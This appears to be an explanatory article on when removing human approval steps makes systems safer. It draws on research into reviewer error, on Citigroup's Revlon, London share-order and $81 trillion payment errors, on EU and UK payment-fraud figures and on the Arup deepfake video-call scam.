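# When removing human approval steps makes automated systems safer

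## What an approval step does and how to measure it

An approval step is a point where an otherwise automatic system waits for a person to allow or refuse a specific action, such as a payment or a change to a program. Such steps are common in banking, medicine, web security, software development and law, and more recently in AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

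Organisations add approval steps because a person may notice what the software missed, and because a named person can then answer for the result. But the approver may agree out of habit or lack the information needed to judge. Attackers may also deceive or pressure the approver into granting access or approval. This is called social engineering, and it works only where a person has something to grant. Removing an approval step can therefore make a system safer if the replacement stops more harm than the person did, or if attackers were using the step to get in.

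*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms for human supervision. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. Only the person in the loop performs an approval step. A soft block, a warning that its recipient can override, is a weak approval step in which the approver is often the person who wanted the action.

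An approval step can be replaced with a hard block, an automated reviewer, a check after the event, or nothing. A hard block is a limit that the person who meets it cannot override, such as a ceiling on the size of a transfer. It does not become less reliable with repeated use, and nobody can talk that person into making an exception, but it also stops legitimate actions that its designers did not foresee. An automated reviewer is software that allows or blocks each action in place of a human approver. It can make distinctions that a fixed limit cannot and costs little per action, but it has blind spots that an attacker can search for. With a check after the event, the action goes ahead and someone looks for damage later, which works only for actions that can be undone. Removing the approval step without replacing it is reasonable if the human approver was catching almost nothing.

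### Three rates and a formula

Comparing these options takes three rates. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer, human or machine, stops. The false rejection rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops. The base rate is the share of all reviewed actions that are harmful. The expected net benefit of a review, per action reviewed, is then

p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·D − c − A

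where p is the base rate, h the catch rate, L the loss from a harmful action, f the false rejection rate, D the cost of stopping a harmless action and c the cost of the review itself. The last term, A, is the extra loss that the step creates by existing: an approver whom an attacker can deceive, colleagues who take less care because someone else will look, or damage done by delay.

Rubber-stamping means approving something without examining it. A person who approves everything has a catch rate and a false rejection rate of zero, so the expression reduces to −c − A. The step then costs money and adds risk without preventing anything.

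The numbers in this example are invented. A system carries out 10,000 actions a week, of which 10 are harmful. Each harmful action that goes through costs $5,000, and each harmless action that someone stops costs $20. In one arrangement, a person glances at every action, at a cost of 50 cents each, and catches 10% of the harmful ones. In the other, software picks out the 100 riskiest actions, which include 8 of the 10 harmful ones, and the person reviews only those, spending $5 worth of time on each and catching 60% of the harmful ones among them. The careful reviewer is also more suspicious and stops 10% of the harmless actions they review, compared with 1% for the hurried reviewer.

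| Invented example, one week | Person asked about all 10,000 | Person asked about the 100 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among those reviewed | 10 | 8 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 1 | 4.8 |
| Harmless actions stopped | about 100 | about 9 |
| Loss prevented | $5,000 | $24,000 |
| Cost of stopping harmless actions | about $2,000 | about $180 |
| Cost of review | $5,000 | $500 |
| Net benefit, leaving out A | about −$2,000 | about $23,300 |

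Asking a person about only the riskiest 1% of actions stops almost five times as much harm as asking about all of them. It also makes each refusal more likely to be correct. A person who reviews every action refuses about 101, of which 100 are harmless, and colleagues will soon learn to treat a refusal as a nuisance. When the person sees only the riskiest 100, about one refusal in three is correct.

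The result depends on the sorting software. If its list held only one of the 10 harmful actions, the careful reviewer would stop 0.6 a week on average, fewer than the hurried one. The base rate matters just as much. With these costs, glancing at everything would become worthwhile at about 14 harmful actions in 10,000. A can also outweigh the rest. If having an approver let an attacker persuade that person to allow one more harmful action each week, that would cancel the entire saving from glancing at all 10,000.

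An approval step with a positive net benefit may still be worth replacing if an alternative would do better. Removing a review that costs more than it saves makes financial sense, but more harmful actions will get through unless something else stops them. Stopping a harmless action can also cause harm, for instance when it delays a treatment.

The catch rate is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because harmful actions that nobody notices go unrecorded. An approver who allows 99.9% of requests may be checking carefully or not checking at all, and the log would look the same. One solution is to plant known cases. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require this in airline baggage screening. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real traveller's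 bag, and tells a screener who spots it that it was a test. In the American version, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

Most approval steps have no such test. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently, and proposes that organisations test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority they need. It also suggests examining past cases to see whether reviewers could have changed the outcome. This supplements the catch rate by helping to explain a low one.

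### Checks in series

Organisations often respond to a missed failure by adding another reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers miss the same things. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same action 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all their misses come from the same mistaken belief, for example that any message from a certain address is genuine, they miss the same 10%, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first missed. A check is independent if it uses different information or assumptions from the check before it, so that the two are unlikely to fail together.

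Real reviewers fall between the two extremes, and researchers can measure where in simple tasks. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for a letter T among Ls and saw each display twice, in shuffled order. If misses were random, the chance of missing the same T both times would be the product of the two miss rates, whereas if something about the display caused the miss, a person who missed the T once would miss it again. On a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (fixed by the display), the results averaged 0.20 for letters standing apart and 0.30 for letters in crowded clusters. Volunteers missed 22% of the Ts that stood apart. At 0.20, two looks would miss roughly 8% of them, compared with 5% if the looks were fully independent and 22% if the second look found nothing new.

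This is fairly good news for second reviewers, but the conditions were favourable. Half of the displays contained a T, and nobody suggested an answer to the volunteers beforehand. Approval steps usually lack both conditions. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that people who correct labels proposed by a machine make more systematic errors than people who work from scratch. Agreement among such reviewers can therefore overstate their accuracy, since the same suggestion influenced all of them. Rarity has a similar effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that people who look for rare events tend to answer "no", and that this bias does not average out across reviewers. Becker and colleagues report mixed results from experiments on pairs of people searching for rare targets. A second searcher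 reduced the problem in one experiment but not in another.

The same reasoning applies when a person reviews the actions a machine has let through. The person adds only the harmful actions they catch among the machine's misses, however many they would catch working alone. In another invented case, a machine stops 90 of 100 harmful actions and a person working alone would stop 60. If the person also catches 60% of the 10 that the machine missed, the two together stop 96. But those 10 may well be the ones that look most legitimate, and if the person catches only one of them, the total is 91.

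A person who sees only what the machine has flagged cannot raise the catch rate above the machine's own. They can reduce false rejections, but they can also fail to act on a correct flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compares two versions of review in a simulation of SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In one, staff reviewed only the cases that AI had flagged. In the other, they also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, instead of the 80% first assumed, 17 jurisdictions reached their target under the flag-only version and 25 under the combined one. However, flagged cases in the combined version received no further ordinary review, so any error that staff failed to correct after the flag remained.

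A machine's accuracy alone does not determine how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Why reviewers miss things

The invented reviewer who saw everything caught 10%, and the one who saw little caught 60%. A gap in that direction is plausible for several reasons. The simplest is habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal. It is a basic form of learning, found even in animals with very small nervous systems. The response fades faster when the signal comes often, recovers somewhat after a pause, and tends to return when the signal changes noticeably. Habituation differs from tiredness, which dulls the response to everything. A request for approval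 is especially easy to habituate to because it tends to look the same each time and accepting it usually does no harm.

Alert fatigue is a broader term for people paying less attention to warnings when there are many of them and most are irrelevant. It is partly a sensible response, since someone who has read 200 irrelevant warnings has some reason to expect that the next will be irrelevant too. A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends partly on how many prompts the system shows. Each additional prompt makes people a little less attentive to the others, and this loss belongs under A in the formula.

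Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguish errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong suggestion without checking it, from errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. An approver can make both kinds of error. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise found that people are more likely to trust a machine too much when its output is harder to check. They also found that more accurate machines can increase this excess trust, because people stop questioning a system they have come to see as reliable.

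Estimates of its size vary widely. The largest comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the following 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. At the low end, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That total includes assessments in which the advice was right, so the gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors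 larger.

People also err by trusting AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the United States Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In the formula, automation bias lowers the catch rate and excessive distrust raises the false rejection rate, and the same reviewer may show both on different days. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

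Designers can change how much effort it takes to reject a suggestion. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by AI from company reports. Some participants only had to flag an error, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect, and participants who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors. Many approval steps make the mistake of letting people agree with one click but requiring them to write an explanation or find another way to finish the job if they refuse.

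### The low-prevalence effect

Even an alert reviewer working without automated help misses a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background and reported whether a tool was present. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

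In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe later described a version that used X-ray images of luggage. Members of the public searched for guns and knives, with the equivalent of 20 threats in 40 bags in one condition and 20 in 1,000 bags in the other. They missed about 20% of the threats when they were common and about 40% of the same threats when they were rare.

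Because the volunteers were not professionals, Wolfe and other researchers repeated the test with newly trained airport screeners and found that training had not removed the effect. The screeners examined five sets of bags, and threats were scarce in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners found a larger share of the threats when threats were more common, and that the improvement carried over into the fifth set.

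Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, have since combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no significant difference between novices and professionals. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80, which is very large), but their ability to tell targets from harmless objects showed no reliable change. Reviewers of rare events can still recognise a threat, but they become reluctant to report it.

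The size of the effect at a real approval step is much less certain. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, with smaller studies reporting more extreme results. They also found a larger effect in experiments that gave people feedback after every trial, and in a few tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Approvers seldom learn immediately whether they were right, so laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem for them. But most of these experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and harmful requests are often far rarer than that. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports data on rarer targets from an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Approving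 a payment or a command depends on judgement as much as on visual search, so none of these percentages can be applied directly to approval steps.

Most attempts to correct the effect have failed. Becker and colleagues cite forced delays before answering and eye trackers that show searchers which areas they have not yet looked at, among others. Planted targets help. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 trials with feedback, either in one block or scattered through the task with a T in every trial, helped the students find a larger share of the real targets, with almost no increase in false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common. When students had to look for both a T and an O, the improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted trials. An organisation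 that tests its approvers with imitations of last year's fraud can therefore expect them to improve mainly at catching that kind of fraud.

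## Three mistaken transactions at Citigroup

Banks rarely allow one employee to send a large payment alone. Under the common four-eyes principle, one person enters the payment and a second approves it, and some transactions need a third person. This makes theft by an insider harder and gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. The rule can fail when an outsider deceives the approvers, but the three errors described here involved no attacker. They happened at Citigroup, a large American bank, between 2020 and 2024. Court findings, regulators' notices and a leaked internal account describe them in unusual detail.

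### The Revlon payment

Citibank, Citigroup's main banking unit, administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest but sent about $894 million, because it also repaid the loan's principal. Revlon had not asked to repay the principal or provided the money for it, so Citibank had sent the lenders its own money.

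The transaction included the principal because of the bank's software. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting lawsuit, found that some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a new one. The simplest way to handle this in Flexcube, the bank's loan program, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank.

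Under Citibank's required "six-eye" approval, a maker entered the transaction, a checker reviewed the entry and an approver gave final permission. To keep the principal inside the bank, the maker had to set three fields, "front", "fund" and "principal", to the wash account. He set only "principal". All three men believed this was enough, although the bank's instructions for Flexcube listed all three fields.

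The checker and the approver could each correctly confirm that the "principal" field contained the wash account, so their catch rate for this error was zero however carefully they checked. This is the extreme case of reviewers who all miss the same things.

Before the payment went out, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, and the user had to confirm. The warning did not give the amount. Because the interest was supposed to be paid, the same warning would have appeared if the maker had filled in every field correctly, so it could not help anyone tell a correct payment from a wrong one.

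The bank found the error the next morning through a routine reconciliation, which compares records of the money that moved with records of what should have moved. This check did not depend on anyone understanding the three fields. By then, the money was in other people's accounts. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but a group of investment managers refused to return more than $500 million. They argued that they had received exactly what Revlon owed and, as Lincoln Daily News reports, that they had no reason to think a sophisticated bank would err so badly. Furman ruled for them in February 2021. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned his ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) because the debt was not due for another three years.

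The reconciliation therefore limited the loss but did not prevent the harm. The bank litigated for two years to establish that it could recover the rest of its money.

### The London share order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary set out to sell $58 million of European shares. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later investigated. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order screen had one field for the order's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the program created a basket of orders in 349 stocks totalling $444 billion.

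The trader did check the entry. One field on the screen normally showed the value of the basket, but its price feed was down, and the program substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, showing 18 lines at a time. Reading them all would have taken 40 screenfuls, and the program did not require it. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) attributes 65 of the warnings to hard blocks and the rest to soft blocks. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them. The most relevant warning came from a soft block that applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list, and it could not show the basket's value because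 market data were missing. A missing price had thus weakened both the field that the trader relied on and the warning that should have corrected it.

Both regulators criticised the pop-up's design, but the length of its list does not fully explain the mistake, because the trader also clicked "OK" on a short second pop-up. Titled "Final Trade Confirmation", it gave the number of orders still in the basket, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times too large. The Revlon warning also failed to stop a transaction, but it did not show an amount. Displaying the amount is evidently not enough if the person has come to treat the confirmation as the last click of a routine task.

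The PRA describes an earlier incident that fits this explanation. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits and sent an order with an unintended limit attached, which caused a minor loss. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether traders in the region were overriding soft blocks appropriately, including in the order system that the London trader later used.

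### What the hard blocks stopped

Two hard blocks applied to the basket. One cancelled any single-stock order worth more than $2 billion, and the other cancelled any order for more than 200 million shares. Together they removed 58 of the 349 orders before the basket went any further.

The FCA gives two figures for the amount stopped before trading began, $248 billion and $255 billion. Its breakdown of the basket explains the difference:

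| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |

The larger figure includes the seven orders that the trading system rejected because data were missing and some markets were closed for the holiday, reasons unrelated to the size of the mistake. A fairer measure of what the hard blocks achieved is therefore $248 billion, or 56% of the basket.

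The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank had never added it to the version of the software used in London. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the whole basket. This seems right despite the missing market data, because the soft block on the same total triggered even though it could not display the value. A hard block on orders that were very large compared with a stock's usual daily trading would also have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup had one, but only for orders that took a different route to the market.

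Hard blocks depend on people too, because someone has to choose the limits and keep them up to date. The firm's trading system suspended an order if the stock's price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the error two years later. The PRA found that traders using a separate system, which gave clients price quotes, had changed a size limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the bank's rules required. Of these changes, 31 were increases. The traders did not know they needed approval.

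Another episode in the PRA's account shows how removing a redundant check can go wrong. In January 2021 staff asked technicians to switch off some checks in one trading system because another system had already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also switched off a separate control against duplicate orders. In May a client's order began generating about 600 smaller orders a second, and it produced more than one million before staff cancelled it. The stock exchange noticed the problem, but the bank's own monitoring teams received no alert because the control that would have sent it was off.

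### Who noticed the falling market

The trading system was to sell the basket gradually over the rest of the day, so a person had some time to intervene. Two teams were responsible for watching. The team that normally monitored such orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the order went through. That desk received 284 alerts, each for an order worth more than $25 million, and did not pass them on. As share prices fell, its staff telephoned trading desks and read the news to find out why, but did not at first connect the fall to Citigroup.

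The other monitoring team used software that filtered its alerts. According to the PRA, the filter removed 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the order was cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake. At 09:07 they opened a screen showing the desk's overall market exposure to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected a positive position of $1.075 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, they cancelled the order at 09:10. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the amount the trading system had accepted. A broad index of European shares had dropped by just over 4% within five minutes of the start of trading, and the firm lost $48 million.

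In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Within two weeks of the error, and before either fine, the firm had given the London desk a $4 billion hard block on baskets, cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million, added the missing limit based on daily trading and returned the price threshold to 5%. All the immediate changes the FCA lists were to automatic limits, and none added another person.

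### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. The Financial Times article *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) describes the episode, drawing on an internal account and people familiar with it.

In mid-March, a filter for possible sanctions breaches stopped four transactions, worth $280 in total, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Staff quickly cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system, so the bank's technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The screen's amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but did not.

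A second official checked the transaction and approved it for processing at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after it was posted, a third employee detected a problem with the bank's account balances. Staff reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The damage from stopping a harmless action, D in the formula, usually looks small for a payment of this size, but here it included the risk of the workaround. A filter blocked a legitimate $280 payment, and the repair moved it from the normal process to an unfamiliar screen where it was easy to make a mistake. The workaround included a review by a second official, but that did not make up for the loss of the normal process's safeguards.

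In *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), a Citigroup spokesperson said that a payment of this size could not have been executed and that preventive controls would have stopped any funds from leaving the bank. That is plausible, since $81 trillion was more than 500 times the bank's market value. But the credit to the customer's account never reached those controls, so the episode did not test them. It is also weak evidence about smaller mistakes, since an extra $81,000 in a set of account balances might go unnoticed for much longer than an extra $81 trillion.

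### Different data instead of more readers

The people who missed these errors were mostly looking at the transaction as someone had entered it, while those who found them were looking at a record of completed payments, the desk's exposure to the market, or account balances. The London case is the clearest evidence that the information being checked matters more than who checks it. The trader who had clicked past a total of $196 billion at 08:56 recognised the problem 11 minutes later on another screen. By then they expected a specific figure, based on the client's trade rather than the mistaken order, and the screen showed a different one.

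A second reader could have the same advantage before a payment goes out. In the Revlon case, someone who compared the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million due in interest would have seen the discrepancy without knowing anything about wash accounts. For the $280 transfer, a second employee could have retyped the amount from the original instruction, and the software could have compared the two entries. Either arrangement needs no more people than the bank already used, but the second person would produce a separate figure to check against the entry instead of just reading it.

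Fixed limits are simpler, but they suit some transactions better than others. A hard block at $4 billion makes sense on a trading desk where no legitimate basket comes near that amount. It would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would still let through an order almost 70 times the intended $58 million unless a limit on single stocks caught it. A limit on loan payments is harder to set. Companies sometimes repay loans of several hundred million dollars in full, and a limit low enough to stop the Revlon payment would also have stopped those repayments. Loan payments are better checked against the amount due that day, which varies from one payment to the next.

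Citigroup drew a similar lesson but put more emphasis on automation. After the Revlon payment, its chief executive, Jane Fraser, called it a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that needed automating, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. More than four years after the payment, the bank said the $81 trillion credit underscored its efforts to automate such processes, according to *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025). The back-up screen shows why automation takes so long to remove this kind of risk. When an automated process fails, a person who has had little practice often has to finish the job by hand.

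### The errors that checkers catch

These three cases became public because the checks failed. When a checker notices an extra zero and sends the payment back, no court or regulator publishes an account of it. Citigroup's checkers may stop thousands of errors for each one they miss, and three failures at one bank cannot rule that out.

The selection of cases may also make the checks that found the errors look more effective than they are. Someone eventually noticed all three mistakes, but errors that reconciliation also misses remain unknown. Hard blocks may look better than they are too, because nobody publishes a list of the legitimate orders they stopped. The cases are better evidence of how a check can fail than of how often it does. The comparison within the London order is somewhat stronger evidence because hard and soft blocks were applied to the same mistake at the same moment, though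 it rests on one decision by one trader. The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders and the soft blocks cancelled none.

Gandel and Franklin obtained an internal Citigroup report on near misses, in which the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. The report listed 13 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Former regulators and bank risk managers told them that near misses above $1 billion were unusual at American banks. But banks do not have to report near misses, so there are no comprehensive figures to compare.

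Even complete figures on near misses would not be enough to calculate a catch rate, because they leave out the errors that checkers stopped. If all 23 of Citigroup's near misses had passed a human checker, and checkers had stopped another 200 errors of that size over the same two years, their catch rate would be about 90%. If they had stopped only 20, it would be about 47%. Neither the bank nor its regulators have published anything that shows which figure is closer to the actual rate.

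The bank's internal audits come closest to showing what share of errors its controls caught, but they measured only whether each control met the auditors' standard. A control can meet that standard and still miss most errors. In November 2020, auditors tested 31 controls, 28 of them manual, on the trading desk that later made the London error, and judged 61% of the 31 effective. The bank could have estimated at least a rough catch rate if it had monitored its soft blocks, recording how often traders cancelled an order after a warning and how often they overrode a warning that turned out to be right.

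Without such figures, the case for removing the second reader is weak, because a review costs so little compared with a large error. If a review costs $20 and a missed error costs $48 million, as the London order did, the review pays for itself by preventing one such error in every 2.4 million transactions, leaving aside delays and wrongly stopped payments. A reviewer who approved nearly everything without checking could still meet that standard. A third reader of the same screen is harder to defend, because in the Revlon case the third reader held the same mistaken belief as the other two.

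## Bank transfers approved by people who have been deceived

In these frauds, unlike in the mistaken payments at Citigroup, a criminal picks someone who can approve a transfer and deceives them into approving it. When the victim pays from their own account, banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. A caller may pretend to be from the victim's bank and urge them to move their savings to a "safe account", or a seller may take payment for a car that does not exist.

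Business email compromise targets employees who can make payments for a company. The criminal breaks into or imitates the email account of an executive or a supplier, then asks for an urgent transfer or says that the supplier's bank details have changed.

An approval step gives little protection against either fraud because the approver is the person the criminal has deceived. The victim has the right to make the payment, knows the password and intends to send the money. When asked "Are you sure?", the victim usually says yes, because the mistake is about who will receive the money or why.

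### What a second proof of identity can stop

The European Union requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. The payer must give two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from their phone. For remote payments, the code is valid only for the amount and payee the payer specified. This makes it hard for a thief to use a stolen password or card number. It does little against a criminal who has persuaded the account holder to pay, because the account holder can supply both proofs and has specified the criminal's account as the payee.

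Payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU and three of its neighbours) came to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Criminals issued the payment order themselves in about 90% of card fraud by value. In credit transfers, which move money from one account to another, manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of the loss by contrast, up from 65% in 2023.

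Fraudulent credit transfers grew by 24% over the same year, to €2.5 billion. Together, these figures imply that losses from manipulated payers rose from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion and accounted for all of the growth, while losses from all other transfer fraud fell from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion.

The second proof of identity appears to work well for cards. Within the EEA, card payments without it had twice the fraud rate of payments with it. The rate was three times as high by value where the shop's bank was outside the EEA. The comparison is observational, and the two groups contain different kinds of payment, but the gap appeared in every period that the EBA and ECB examined.

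Banks may skip the second proof for a remote payment that their software rates as low-risk, if they accept liability for any unauthorised loss. This replaces an approval step with an automated risk check. In 2024, card payments exempted in this way had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09% by value, compared with 0.091% for all remote card payments. The risk check seems to have made up for the missing step, but without making these payments clearly safer than the rest.

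Among credit transfers, by contrast, payments with strong authentication have the higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB say this is because many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, where there is little fraud, while banks apply the second proof to larger and riskier payments. This explanation is plausible, and it means the comparison cannot show how much fraud the second proof prevents in transfers. The EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but that the manipulation of payers will need new measures.

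### Losses in Britain and the United States

Britain publishes the most detailed figures on deceived payers. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, puts losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud at £576.4 million in 2025, across about 248,000 cases. Those losses rose 19% from the previous year, while losses from unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, fell 5% to £703.4 million.

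Banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal through unauthorised fraud. UK Finance gives no comparable figure for APP fraud. It would be hard to calculate, because a customer who sees through a scam and abandons the payment may never tell the bank why.

UK Finance divides APP fraud into two groups. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a genuine person or organisation, but the money goes to a criminal. In malicious payee fraud, the victim pays the intended person, who turns out to be a criminal.

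| UK losses from APP fraud | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious redirection** | **£220m** | **£284m** | **£139m** |
| False invoices and changed bank details | £68.8m | £56.7m | £41.3m |
| Impersonating a chief executive | £4.8m | £12.7m | £5.6m |
| Impersonating police or bank staff | £90.9m | £137.3m | £55.5m |
| Impersonating other organisations | £55.8m | £77.5m | £36.9m |
| **Malicious payee** | **£201m** | **£299m** | **£437m** |
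| Goods that never arrive | £51.1m | £64.1m | £118.1m |
| Fake investments | £109.4m | £171.7m | £221.5m |
| Romance scams | £17.8m | £30.9m | £39.2m |
| Fees paid in advance | £22.2m | £32.1m | £58.4m |

Business email compromise is mostly classed as false invoice fraud or chief executive impersonation. Businesses bore 68% of the losses from false invoices in 2025. UK Finance notes that businesses routinely make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot.

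In the United States, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025. Only investment fraud cost more, at $8.6 billion. Most of the money lost to business email compromise was sent by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop.

### The video call at Arup

In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a "confidential transaction". It appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a phishing email, according to *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), a summary published by the University of Hong Kong.

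He then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues he recognised, and set his doubts aside. The other participants were deepfakes, convincing imitations of real people made with AI. Gangcuangco's *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million* quotes a police officer who told reporters that "everyone [he saw] was fake". The employee sent HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts. Dezeen reports that he learned of the fraud when he raised the matter with the firm's headquarters. Arup said the criminals had not compromised any of its internal systems.

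The employee was right to suspect the message, but seeing several familiar faces on a video call seemed to settle the question. The call was not an independent check, because the criminals behind the message also controlled it. It was understandable that he trusted what he saw, since Hong Kong's police had never before seen criminals use a fake video conference in this way, according to the South China Morning Post.

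An independent check would have used contact details that the criminals had not supplied. The employee could have looked up the chief financial officer's number in the company directory, or asked headquarters whether it knew of the transaction. He asked headquarters only after the money had gone. The request for secrecy probably helped the criminals by giving him a reason not to mention the payments to anyone else.

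A second approver in Hong Kong would probably have shared the false belief if they had joined the same call or accepted a colleague's account of it. The people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment also shared a false belief.

### Matching the name to the account

Banks can give payers information that does not come from the criminal. In Britain, a service called Confirmation of Payee compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account and shows the payer whether they match. Suppose a home buyer receives an email, apparently from their solicitor, with new bank details for the deposit. Even if the email is convincing, the check will show that the account is not in the solicitor's name.

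The check is a soft block, which the customer can override, and a criminal may have prepared an excuse for a mismatch. It also produces no warning if the criminal gives the victim the account's real name. In a fake investment, the victim may know whose account it is and trust that person. At Arup, a name check would have helped only if the names on the five accounts differed from those the criminals had given, or looked wrong to the employee.

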